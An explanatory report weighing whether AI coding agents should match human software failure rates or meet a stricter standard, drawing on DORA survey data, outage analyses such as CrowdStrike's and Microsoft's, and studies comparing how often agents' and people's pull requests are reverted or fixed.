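# Should AI agents be held to the human error rate or to a stricter standard?

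## What would it mean to hold an AI agent to the human error rate?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In software, an agent can edit code, run tests and deploy the result, which until recently was work for programmers. Both agents and people sometimes make faulty changes, so anyone who lets an agent do this work must decide how often it may fail. One common answer is that it should fail no more often than a person, and another is that a machine should have to do better.

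In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop runs a payment service, the program that charges customers' cards. Some charges fail because the bank's computer responds too slowly, so an engineer asks an agent to make the service try again when that happens. The agent edits three files, runs the tests, which pass, and deploys the new version for real customers. But the real bank sometimes takes the money and then responds late, and the tests use a stand-in for the bank that never does this. For forty minutes the service charges some customers twice, until an engineer notices the complaints and restores the old version.

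Human programmers make this mistake too. The shop's owner might reasonably ask whether an engineer would have done better, and the answer depends a good deal on which engineer the owner means and what counts as better.

### From edit to repair

A software change starts as an edit to a private copy of the code, where its author can run the tests and has the first chance to catch an error. The author then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can check before it goes into the project. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes how this works with an agent on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. A developer types an instruction in plain language, the agent drafts the change, and the draft becomes a normal pull request.

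An automated system then builds the program and runs the tests again, often a fuller set. Next, another person reviews the change and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. The reviewer is the most likely to catch the double charge, because a colleague who knew how banks behave would have asked what happens if the first attempt went through. If the change is accepted, the team merges it into the project's main copy and deploys it. Careful teams deploy to a small share of users first and watch for trouble, which gives them one more chance to catch a fault before it reaches everyone.

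After that point, a team can only repair the fault. It can roll back to the previous version, as the shop did. It can also make a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one, or a follow-up fix, which corrects the fault and keeps the rest. The usual measure of these failures is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair. The double charge would count as one failure, and so would a deployment that took the shop's help pages offline for two minutes.

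Nobody reviewed the change in the payment case. Rojas writes that agents' pull requests go through the same review and merge process as everyone else's, but that process does not always include a person. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in significant projects and found a human reviewer on 44% of them. The sample is small, and the share varied sharply between agents.

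### How much code agents now write

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes these figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own platform. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so Rojas treats the share as a minimum. EconoTimes adds that the figures measure activity, not quality.

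Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found a visible agent mark on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October, whereas GitHub's totals generally include private projects too. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* put the AI-written share of code, rather than pull requests, at 52.7% across more than 500 organisations between April and June 2026, up from 24% two quarters earlier. Some of that rise may be due to how the share was measured. Reock's company, DX, explained in *AI generated merged code holds steady at 30* (2026) that it had been asking developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written, and that it planned to change the method. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) put Google's share at 75% of new code in April, subject to engineers' approval.

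These shares mix code that an agent wrote on its own with code that a person wrote with an AI tool's help, and the line between the two depends partly on definitions. Jellyfish (2026), a company that sells engineering analytics, counts a pull request as agent-generated if an agent opened it or made any commit (a saved step of work) in it, so a person may have written most of it.

### Parity and the stricter standard

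Both answers to the shop owner's question use a human baseline, which is the measured error rate of a stated group of people doing the same kind of work under stated conditions. Parity means accepting an agent once its error rate is no higher than the baseline. The stricter standard requires the agent to do better than the baseline, either by a stated margin or on stated kinds of error.

Suppose 4 in 100 deployments by people fail, the industry benchmark Reock uses. Under parity, an agent may then fail up to 4 times in 100. A stricter standard might allow only half the human rate, or 2 failures in 100. Another might allow 4 failures in 100 overall but require the agent to cause at most half as many double charges as people do.

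People who favour parity point out that somebody has to do the work. If the shop rejects an agent that fails as often as its engineers, the engineers do the job, customers see just as many failures, and the shop loses whatever time or money the agent would have saved.

People who favour the stricter standard answer that an agent can make far more changes than a human engineer, and that thousands of companies may use the same model and so share its blind spots. They add that nobody can discipline an agent or hold it responsible after a failure.

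### Four choices inside "the human error rate"

The definition of a human baseline leaves its blanks open: a *stated* group, *stated* conditions. Whoever sets the bar has to fill them in.

The human error rate depends on which people are measured. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems' general abilities with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. That sample may suit a test of general ability, but it makes little sense for an agent that makes changes to a payment service, since most adults could not do that work at all.

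At the other end of the range, the human baseline is an expert. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with research experience on the topics of their tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline. This is a much higher standard than the average expert's performance. For example, if two experts each fail a task 20% of the time, independently of each other, taking the better attempt cuts the human error rate to 4%, because it fails only when both experts do.

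For software, there is also a case for comparing the agent with an engineer and a reviewing colleague together, because many teams produce changes that way. It also matters whether the people have AI tools. The experts in *TasteVal* had an AI model to write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. After finding that more than 90% of the industry used AI, Reock stopped comparing users with non-users because there was no control group. A baseline for unaided programmers would now probably have to come from old records or a specially arranged trial.

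A human error rate has to be reported with a description of the group it was measured on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how developers recruited them. It gives two reasons that also apply to software. Small samples make baselines noisy, and outsiders can do little with a claim about "expert" performance if they don't know what kind of expert it means.

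An error rate depends on which errors are counted. The change failure rate covers only faults that need immediate repair, so it misses a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker can exploit) that goes unnoticed for a year, and clumsy code that slows down the next engineer. Even with a narrower definition, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Andrew Ng, who ran a company that automates factory inspection, recalls in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* that experts sometimes disagreed about whether a mark on a product was a scratch. When experts disagree, part of the error rate measured for both them and the machine reflects that disagreement rather than mistakes.

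Ng also argues that a hospital could have good reason not to use a system that reads X-rays, even if it beats radiologists on overall accuracy, because the hospital also cares about safety, bias and rare conditions. Similarly, double charges could make up a tiny part of all the shop's failures and still be the part its owner cares about most.

An error rate is a count of errors divided by something, which for software could be changes, lines of code, tasks or months. Reock's data show how much these rates can diverge. Over four quarters, the median output per engineer rose 37%, measured in pull requests weighted for complexity, and over the period of rapid AI adoption, the size of pull requests nearly doubled. If the failure rate per change had stayed the same, failures per engineer per month would have risen by roughly 37%, while failures per line would have fallen by nearly half.

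Counting errors per line also rewards padding, because an agent that writes 200 lines where 100 would do halves its error rate without removing any faults. Counting per task can give a different rate from counting per change. If an agent splits one task into three changes and gets one wrong, its error rate is 33% per change and 100% per task.

An agent's errors can be counted in its drafts or in what reaches customers, but the second count also reflects the work of tests and reviewers. The two counts may differ widely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms, using the different dates at which the firms adopted AI tools to isolate the tools' effects. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Reviewers also ask for revisions over style, so these results don't measure errors directly,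 but they suggest that the failure rate after deployment could hold steady even as the amount of correction before deployment grows.

The easiest mistake in this comparison is to measure human and agent errors at different stages of the work. The change failure rate counts deployments, so for a team that reviews its work, the human figure already leaves out the errors that reviewers caught. Comparing an agent's unreviewed drafts with that figure makes the agent look worse than it is.

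An invented example compares the four choices. In one month the shop's engineers deploy 500 changes averaging 100 lines each, and 20 of them fail. The agent deploys 1,000 changes averaging 200 lines each, and 36 fail. The shop applies parity throughout. The first row compares the agent with all the engineers and counts every failure, per change, after review. Each later row alters one of those choices.

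| What the shop compares | Engineers | Agent | Under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engineers, all failures, per change, after review | 4.0% | 3.6% | Passes |
| Senior engineers only | 2.0% | 3.6% | Fails |
| Only failures that charge a customer wrongly | 0.2% | 0.5% | Fails |
| Failures per 1,000 lines | 0.40 | 0.18 | Passes |
| Failures per month | 20 | 36 | Fails |
| Faulty drafts, before review | 12% | 15% | Fails |

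Every row describes the same agent. How errors are counted can matter more than the choice between parity and the stricter standard. A shop that required half the human rate, counted per line, would accept this agent, at 0.18 against a limit of 0.20, while a shop that required only parity, counted per month, would reject it.

Some of these verdicts are less certain than others. The row on wrong charges rests on a single human failure in 500 changes. With three failures, the engineers' rate would have been 0.6% and the agent would have passed. The monthly row penalizes the agent for doing twice as much work. That seems unfair if the shop wanted the extra changes, but fair if the owner is worried about how many evenings the engineers spend on repairs.

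## How often do changes made by people fail?

The invented shop's engineers broke something in 4% of their deployments, which would make them unusually careful. In Google's long-running survey of software teams, about five in six respondents reported a higher rate.

The survey comes from DORA, a research group that grew out of studies begun in 2013 and became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It is the obvious source for a human baseline, although DORA designed the survey to find patterns among teams, not to serve as a benchmark.

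### What DORA counts

DORA uses two measures of how often deployments go wrong. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to an incident in production (the live version that customers use).

Suppose a team deploys 100 times in a month. Four of those deployments break something, another four are urgent fixes for those failures, and seven more fix bugs that customers found in much older versions. The change failure rate is 4%, because four deployments broke something. The rework rate is 11%, because eleven deployments were fixes.

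DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change failure rate was repeatedly an outlier among its measures, according to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), a review by an analyst firm that has Google as a client. DORA had been using the change failure rate and the time a team takes to restore service as two signs of stability. It had long suspected that the change failure rate was a stand-in for how much repair work a team has to do, so it began asking about repair work directly.

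The survey questions are looser than the definitions. Respondents estimate what percentage of changes "result in degraded service" and then need a remedy, but the word "immediate" does not appear. For rework, they estimate the share of unplanned deployments that fixed a bug users could see, though many such bugs never amount to an incident. Two respondents could therefore both give valid answers even if one counts only this week's rollbacks and the other includes a bug from last spring.

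### The spread between teams

Until 2024 DORA sorted teams into four tiers. In that year's report, the change failure rate was 5% for the "elite" tier, 20% for "high", 10% for "medium" and 40% for "low". The "high" tier had a higher rate than the "medium" tier because DORA chose to rank a faster group of teams above a more stable one. A company that held its agent to the "high" tier's rate would therefore allow it to fail twice as often as a "medium" team.

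DORA set its tiers each year from clusters in that year's survey answers, so the failure rate for each tier changed from year to year. In 2025 it replaced the tiers with seven team profiles, which also cover factors such as burnout and friction, and published the full distribution of answers.

| Rate the respondent gave | Share of respondents, change failure rate | Share of respondents, rework rate |
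|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

If the answers are spread evenly within each band, the median change failure rate is about 12% and the median rework rate is about 15%. Roughly one respondent in twelve reported that at most 2% of changes fail, while more than one in six reported that over 32% do.

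These figures are people's estimates of their own teams' records, sorted into wide bands. Some respondents presumably checked a dashboard, while others guessed. DORA accepts this imprecision because it wants teams to follow their own trend over time, and a rough figure is good enough for that. The imprecision matters more if someone wants to use the figure as a limit for an agent.

DORA's survey also counts respondents rather than deployments. If one team deploys 1,000 times a year with 20 failures and another deploys 10 times with 3 failures, their failure rates are 2% and 30%, which average 16%. But only 23 of their 1,010 combined deployments failed, or 2.3%. About 16% of DORA's respondents deploy several times a day and about 24% deploy less than once a month, so the effect could be large, and no one can correct for it using the published tables.

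This may partly explain why DX's benchmark, the 4% that the shop's engineers matched, is so much lower. Even that figure is less steady than it looks, since many organisations' rates in DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* swing by as much as 3 percentage points. An agent that failed 10% of the time would pass if held to the rate of DORA's median respondent but fail badly if held to DX's benchmark, though both figures are called change failure rate.

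### What code histories and outage records add

Researchers can identify changes that introduced bugs without relying on anyone's memory by working backwards from fixes. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) introduced the usual method. It starts with a change that fixed a known bug, then searches the project's history for the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered. Researchers treat that earlier change as the source of the bug.

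Kamei and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, applied versions of this method to six open-source projects, using data from well before AI coding tools. Bugs were introduced by 5% of changes in Mozilla, 14% in two parts of the programming tool Eclipse, 25% in the database PostgreSQL, 31% in the email program Columba and 36% in Bugzilla, the bug tracker built by Mozilla's developers. The rate can therefore differ sevenfold between projects with the same parent organisation.

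Some of that difference may come from record-keeping, because the method works best where developers note which bug each fix addresses. It also wrongly flags harmless changes, such as one that only tidied the faulty line, and it misses bugs that nobody has found. If the shop's engineers had fixed the double charge only by adding new lines, the method would have had no old line to trace. Still, these figures come from the code's history and include faults that surfaced months later, which a count of rollbacks leaves out. However, they are rates per code change, and one deployment may contain many changes.

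Other studies count the faults left in finished software. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the group of about 260 people who wrote the space shuttle's flight software. The last three versions of the program, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, compared with Fishman's figure of around 5,000 for commercial programs of similar complexity. By his account, the group's members were not geniuses. They worked normal hours, planned every change in great detail before writing any code, and treated each error as a flaw in their process that might have let other errors through. The group cost about $35 million a year for a single program. Most companies would not pay that much for a website, so what counts as a normal human failure rate depends partly on how much an organisation is willing to pay to avoid failure.

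Other figures measure the share of outages that changes cause. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer and colleagues, 2018) reported what had triggered outages at Google between 2010 and 2017, based on the reviews that engineers write after each one. New versions of programs triggered 37%, and changes to configuration settings triggered another 31%. These percentages don't show how often changes fail, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. Changes could trigger 68% of outages even if only one change in 100,000 triggered one. The figures do justify the attention that change failures get, since hardware faults accounted for only about 2% of outages.

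### Two large failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a feature that required 21 inputs, although the program that used it supplied only 20. The files sent in March and April accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never checked it. The July file was the first that required the check. The software tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

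Several checks could have prevented this. The tests accepted any value for the 21st input, and the tool that validated new files was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would arrive. CrowdStrike also sent this kind of file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't easily download a correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand.

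The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 followed a similar course. In July, Microsoft had updated Windows on its gateway servers, which connect users to its email service (Exchange Online) and many of its other services. The update contained a defect that made processor cores queue for the same resource under heavy load, and the queue was worse on servers with more cores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed these tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

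On 12 November, some servers were out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says this combination was within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. Servers began to lock up, and an automatic safety system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that barriers that should have kept the failure inside one region also failed.

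365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were little help because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. They began to roll it out about 15 hours after the outage started. Recovery was quicker in October 2025, when a faulty configuration brought down parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The company could go back to the last configuration known to work, and the outage ended in about eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

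Microsoft said on 13 November that the Microsoft 365 outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The statement is good evidence that no agent set off the failure, but weaker evidence about who wrote the July Windows update. It blamed a network capacity upgrade, and Microsoft's preliminary report traced the outage to a defect in the update two days later. The statement doesn't rule out that an engineer wrote the update with an AI tool's help, as most engineers now write code.

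Microsoft's account of the missing servers also changed. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the loss of nearly 14% of capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but in the final report it attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. Microsoft needed a week to settle what had happened, even with all its logs, so a survey respondent who estimates how many changes "caused" a failure is probably relying on some guesswork.

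How to count the outage is also unclear. Anyone applying DORA's definition in July would have recorded the update as a success because it needed no immediate repair. The emergency update in November would add only one deployment to the rework rate, even though the outage reached 74 countries.

### Why there is no single human rate

These sources give different failure rates, and in most cases the difference has little to do with how careful the programmers were. In DORA's survey, the median is about 12% when respondents are asked about failed changes and about 15% when they are asked about rework. The share of changes that introduce bugs is 5% in one project and 36% in another. Counting only severe failures, such as those that lock users out for an hour, would remove most of the failures in DORA's figures, but nobody knows exactly how many because the survey has no question about severity.

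Reported failure rates also depend on monitoring. A team that watches its live service closely finds more faults, and so reports a higher failure rate than an equally careful team that waits for customers to complain. A company that improved its monitoring when it brought in an agent could easily conclude that the agent had made things worse. To compare the agent's failure rate with its engineers', it would have to apply the new monitoring to the engineers' changes as well.

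Code that hasn't changed can also start to fail when conditions change. Microsoft's update had no failures for more than three months and then disabled most of the gateway. An error rate measured in a quiet period, whether for a human baseline or an agent's trial, may therefore be too low for a busy one.

### Are people far more reliable than this?

These rates, even the good ones, seem to conflict with the common view that people are extremely reliable when it matters. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates this reliability. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. The essay gives similar estimates for pilots, surgeons and people who handle guns, and compares them with a very good AI text generator from that period, which was reliable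 about 99.997% of the time. By these figures, people are roughly 100,000 times more reliable.

Most of the gap between people's rates of ordinary failure and disaster comes from the denominator, so it is weak evidence that parity might be easy for agents on ordinary failures but far out of reach on disasters. One reply to the essay points out that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Drivers make many small decisions and can correct most of the bad ones with the next. Dividing rare deaths by the number of small decisions produces a tiny rate for almost any activity.

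The same arithmetic works for the shop. Its engineers deployed 500 changes of 100 lines each, and one of them charged a customer wrongly. If each line takes ten decisions, that is one serious error in 500,000 decisions, or a reliability of 99.9998%. The agent deployed 1,000 changes of 200 lines each and caused five wrong charges, or one in 400,000 decisions. Measured per decision, the engineers and the agent both look excellent and almost equal, but per change the agent was two and a half times as likely to charge a customer wrongly.

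The essay also compares two different kinds of error. The machine's figure is a rate of faulty outputs, few of which would hurt anyone, while the human figure counts only deaths. Drivers misjudge things all the time, but they avoid crashes by slowing down when they are unsure. A fair comparison would count either faulty outputs or disasters for both.

Several replies question whether people deserve the credit for this reliability. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars to reduce the harm from drivers' mistakes, and surgery was much deadlier before better tools, procedures and training. Another reply argues that this makes no practical difference, because if people are reliable only inside a system built around them, and machines can't yet use that system as well, people are still the safer choice. That seems right, but it means the human baseline has to include the system.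 For software, the baseline is the engineer together with the tests, the reviewer and the gradual rollout. CrowdStrike's engineers made a small, common kind of programming mistake about the number of inputs, and it became a disaster because no later check caught it.

Despite these objections, the essay is right that average performance is a poor guide to the worst cases, and that ordinary tests are too small to measure them. Its example is a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The test has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that fails once in a million times from one that fails once in 10,000. The same limit applies to people. No company has enough disasters in its own records to calculate how often its engineers cause one, so the human baseline is least certain for the failures that people worry about most.

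### The loss of an AI-free baseline

A company that wanted to measure how often changes made by people fail would now have trouble finding people who work without AI. In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, up from roughly 75% the year before. Half of the users had started by April 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of developers using AI was close to 100%, according to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026).

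The 2025 figures, and for the most part the 2024 tiers, describe people with AI tools. DORA has no rework rate from before people used these tools, because it only began to ask about rework in 2024. In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. The survey's figures are therefore a reasonable baseline for people who have AI assistants but direct most of the work themselves. Later surveys will probably be less suitable as a baseline for this group.

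The few people who still don't use AI are a poor baseline for human error. They may work on old systems or for employers that forbid the tools, and either could affect their failure rate for reasons unrelated to AI. Old records avoid that problem, but a company that used its own failure rate from 2021 would be comparing today's agent with people who worked on an older version of the system, with different tests and monitoring. The label "human" is also less informative than it used to be, because studies that compare agents' pull requests with people's usually classify each one by the account that opened it, and a person may have opened one full of AI-written code.

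A baseline measured on people who use AI tools can also drift. DORA found that AI use is associated with less stable delivery, which suggests that the tools might make a team's changes fail more often. If they do, the human failure rate rises, and an agent can match it more easily without improving. If the tools improve and failures fall, the standard becomes stricter. A company can prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at a given date, but it may then keep accepting an agent that does worse than its engineers now do with the same tools.

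## Do changes made by AI agents fail more often than changes made by people?

Two studies from September 2026 had nearly opposite results. In one, projects undid changes made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about half as often as they undid changes made by people. In the other, agents' changes needed repair about 1.6 times as often as people's, and Codex had the highest repair rate of the five agents. Both studies use the public dataset AIDev and cover agents from December 2024 to July 2025.

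### How AIDev tells agents from people

The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that carry the marks coding agents often leave. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe the search rules in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot put their names at the start of the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code) that holds the change. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, opens pull requests from its own account, and Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line that lists Claude as co-author.

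The enlarged version of the *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains all 932,791 agent pull requests that its search found. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The dataset also includes pull requests by people, but only a sample of about 6,600 from 818 of the more popular projects.

### Reverts within 90 days

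In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how many merged pull requests were later reverted. A pull request counted as reverted if, over the next 90 days, any commit to the file it had changed most had a message with wording typical of a revert.

By this count, projects reverted 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were close enough to the human rate that chance could explain the differences. The estimate for Claude Code is especially uncertain because it is based on only 267 merged changes.

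An average across all the agents would be misleading here, because Codex made about three quarters of their changes. The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but the rate for the four other than Codex was about 13%, above the human rate.

The method's main weakness is that it can link a revert to the wrong change. Suppose the shop's agent corrects a spelling mistake in the file that handles payments, and two months later an engineer reverts a colleague's faulty discount code in the same file. The method would count the agent's change as reverted. Kraishan acknowledges that it would also miss a fault that someone repaired by rewriting the lines instead of reverting the change.

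In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted reverts of individual commits and found human rates between 0.9% and 1.6%, depending on which of three agents the projects used. A pull request often contains several commits, so its revert rate should be somewhat higher, but Kraishan's 11.5% is at least seven times as high. Many of the reverts Kraishan counted probably undid other changes.

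Stray reverts would distort the comparison less if they were equally common among agent and human changes, but the two sets of changes come from partly different projects. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects that also had agent changes. Those projects had only 9,750 agent pull requests, while Codex's revert rate alone is based on 17,756, so at least 8,000 of Codex's changes come from projects with no human comparison. Projects may also handle mistakes differently. A large team may require faulty changes to be reverted at once, while someone who works alone may just add a correction. If Codex was more popular with people who work alone, its revert rate could be low whatever the quality of its code.

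### Verified fixes within 30 days

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for follow-up fixes in projects with at least 500 stars and tried to confirm that each one repaired the earlier change. A program first searched for candidates, meaning later pull requests in the same project that merged within 30 days, that AIDev labeled as fixes, and that edited at least one of the same files. Files that nearly every change touches, such as change logs, didn't count.

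Two authors then read 50 of these pairs and judged whether the later pull request fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the remaining 4,716 pairs. One author checked a sample of its classifications. Where the model had classified the later pull request as a fix, it was correct in 27 of 30 cases for agents' changes and 27 of 30 for people's.

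Of the agents' merged changes, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had one verified by this checking. A later pull request that is labeled as a fix and edits the same file usually repairs something else, which is another reason to be wary of counting reverts by file.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges from the same period. Of the 2,012 agent merges, 74 (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of the 4,063 human merges (2.34%). The researchers then compared agents with people within each of the 218 projects that had merges from both, and combined the results into an odds ratio of 1.62. Because fixes were rare, this means that agent merges had a verified fix at roughly 1.6 times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true rate for agents could be only slightly higher than the human rate or more than double it.

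This is stronger evidence than the count of reverts, because it compares changes within projects and checks each link. But the common period is very short. It ends on 28 June 2025, and each merge needed 30 days of follow-up, so only merges up to late May could count. Codex came out on 16 May, so the comparison covers at most its first two weeks. It also includes only four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot, so the ratio of 1.62 mostly reflects Devin and early Codex.

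The human sample may be a bigger problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes among AIDev's own pull requests, which include the agents' fixes but only some of people's. In their data, the agent that made the change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 89.1% of the verified fixes to people's changes. Because each group mostly repairs its own work, gaps in the human sample would lower the human rate much more than the agents' rate.

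A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 5% of changes in both groups need a fix, and that the sample contains all the fixes agents make but only half of those people make. Suppose also that people make 90% of the fixes to human changes and 30% of the fixes to agent changes. The search would then find fixes for 2.75% of human changes and 4.25% of agent changes, a ratio of about 1.5 even though the true rates are equal. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that missed fixes shouldn't distort the comparison because they applied the same rules to both groups. That argument works for fixes missed because they took longer than 30 days, but not for fixes missed because the sample is less complete for people's fixes than for agents'.

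### Why Codex looks best on one measure and worst on the other

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

The verified-fix rates cover each agent's full record, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over a shorter period. The rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on 153 and 63 merges, so only the other three rates deserve much weight.

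A team can respond to a fault by reverting the change or by making a follow-up fix, so a group may have few reverts just because it usually makes fixes instead, or the reverse. Suppose the shop's engineers and its agent each merge 1,000 changes, and 50 in each group are faulty. The engineers revert 30 of theirs and fix 20. The agent's users revert 10 and fix 40. The agent's changes then have a third as many reverts as the engineers' but twice as many fixes, even though both groups had the same number of faults.

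People who use Codex may well prefer fixes, because they can ask the agent for a correction in one sentence. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one in three years. At that pace, submitting another pull request is a natural way to correct the last one.

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that projects also merged a larger share of Codex's pull requests (83%) than of Devin's (54%) or Copilot's (43%). A project that accepts nearly everything will probably merge more faults, which could explain why Codex's changes needed so many fixes. But by itself, accepting more changes should also have raised the revert rate. Codex's low revert rate therefore probably has more to do with the kinds of project that used Codex, or with how their owners made repairs,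 than with unusually reliable code.

The two studies may not conflict on Devin. Its changes were reverted more often than people's, and it probably did much of the agent work in the comparison that produced the ratio of 1.62.

### Comparisons inside the same projects

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched agents and people more closely. They collected pull requests up to November 2025 from Python projects in AIDev and divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods. From each period they sampled equal numbers of merged changes by agents and by people, 2,275 of each in total. They then traced later bug fixes back to earlier changes, the same general method that gave the human rates of 5% to 36% in older projects.

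In all four stretches, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stretch, and it was tiny even there. This search covered code histories instead of a sample of pull requests, so it should have missed fewer of the repairs that people made. The 489 Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues began with had more than 220,000 closed pull requests, of which the five agents had opened only 9,428. AIDev's sample of about 6,600 human pull requests must leave out most of what people did.

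However, the tracing tool makes many mistakes. In an earlier test that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug. False alarms that are equally common in both groups make the groups look more alike. For example, if 6% of people's changes and 9% of agents' changes introduce bugs, and the tool wrongly flags another 12% of each, it reports 18% and 21%. Agents' changes then appear about 17% more likely to introduce bugs, when they are really 50% more likely. But equal false alarms can't reverse a difference, so the result is still mild evidence that agents' changes don't introduce bugs much more often than people's.

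Khosravani and Mockus compared individual commits, most of which never pass through a pull request that AIDev would recognise. In data up to autumn 2025, projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of people's. For Aider, another agent, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. A third agent, OpenHands, did worse than people, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. Khosravani and Mockus suggest this may be because developers often use OpenHands in new projects, where they experiment more.

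They also checked who had last edited a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If an agent makes 30% of a project's commits and its work is as buggy as everyone else's, it should have made that last edit about 30% of the time. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This is weaker evidence for the agent than it may seem, because the measure counts only fixes made by people. If agents usually repair their own faults, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the measure leaves out most of those faults.

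A study of infrastructure code, the files that set up an organisation's servers, networks and access rights, shows most clearly why it is important to compare within projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) classified 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They separated agents visible as the author from undisclosed agents, which left traces only in the commits of a pull request that someone else had opened.

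Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests with undisclosed agent work and 78.9% of people's, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The difference fell to 6.2 points when Barrak and colleagues adjusted for size, month and the software tool involved. When they also compared pull requests only with others in the same project, the merge rate for undisclosed agent work was 4.0 points lower than people's. The merge rate for disclosed agent work was 2.6 points lower than people's before these adjustments and 10.4 points lower after them.

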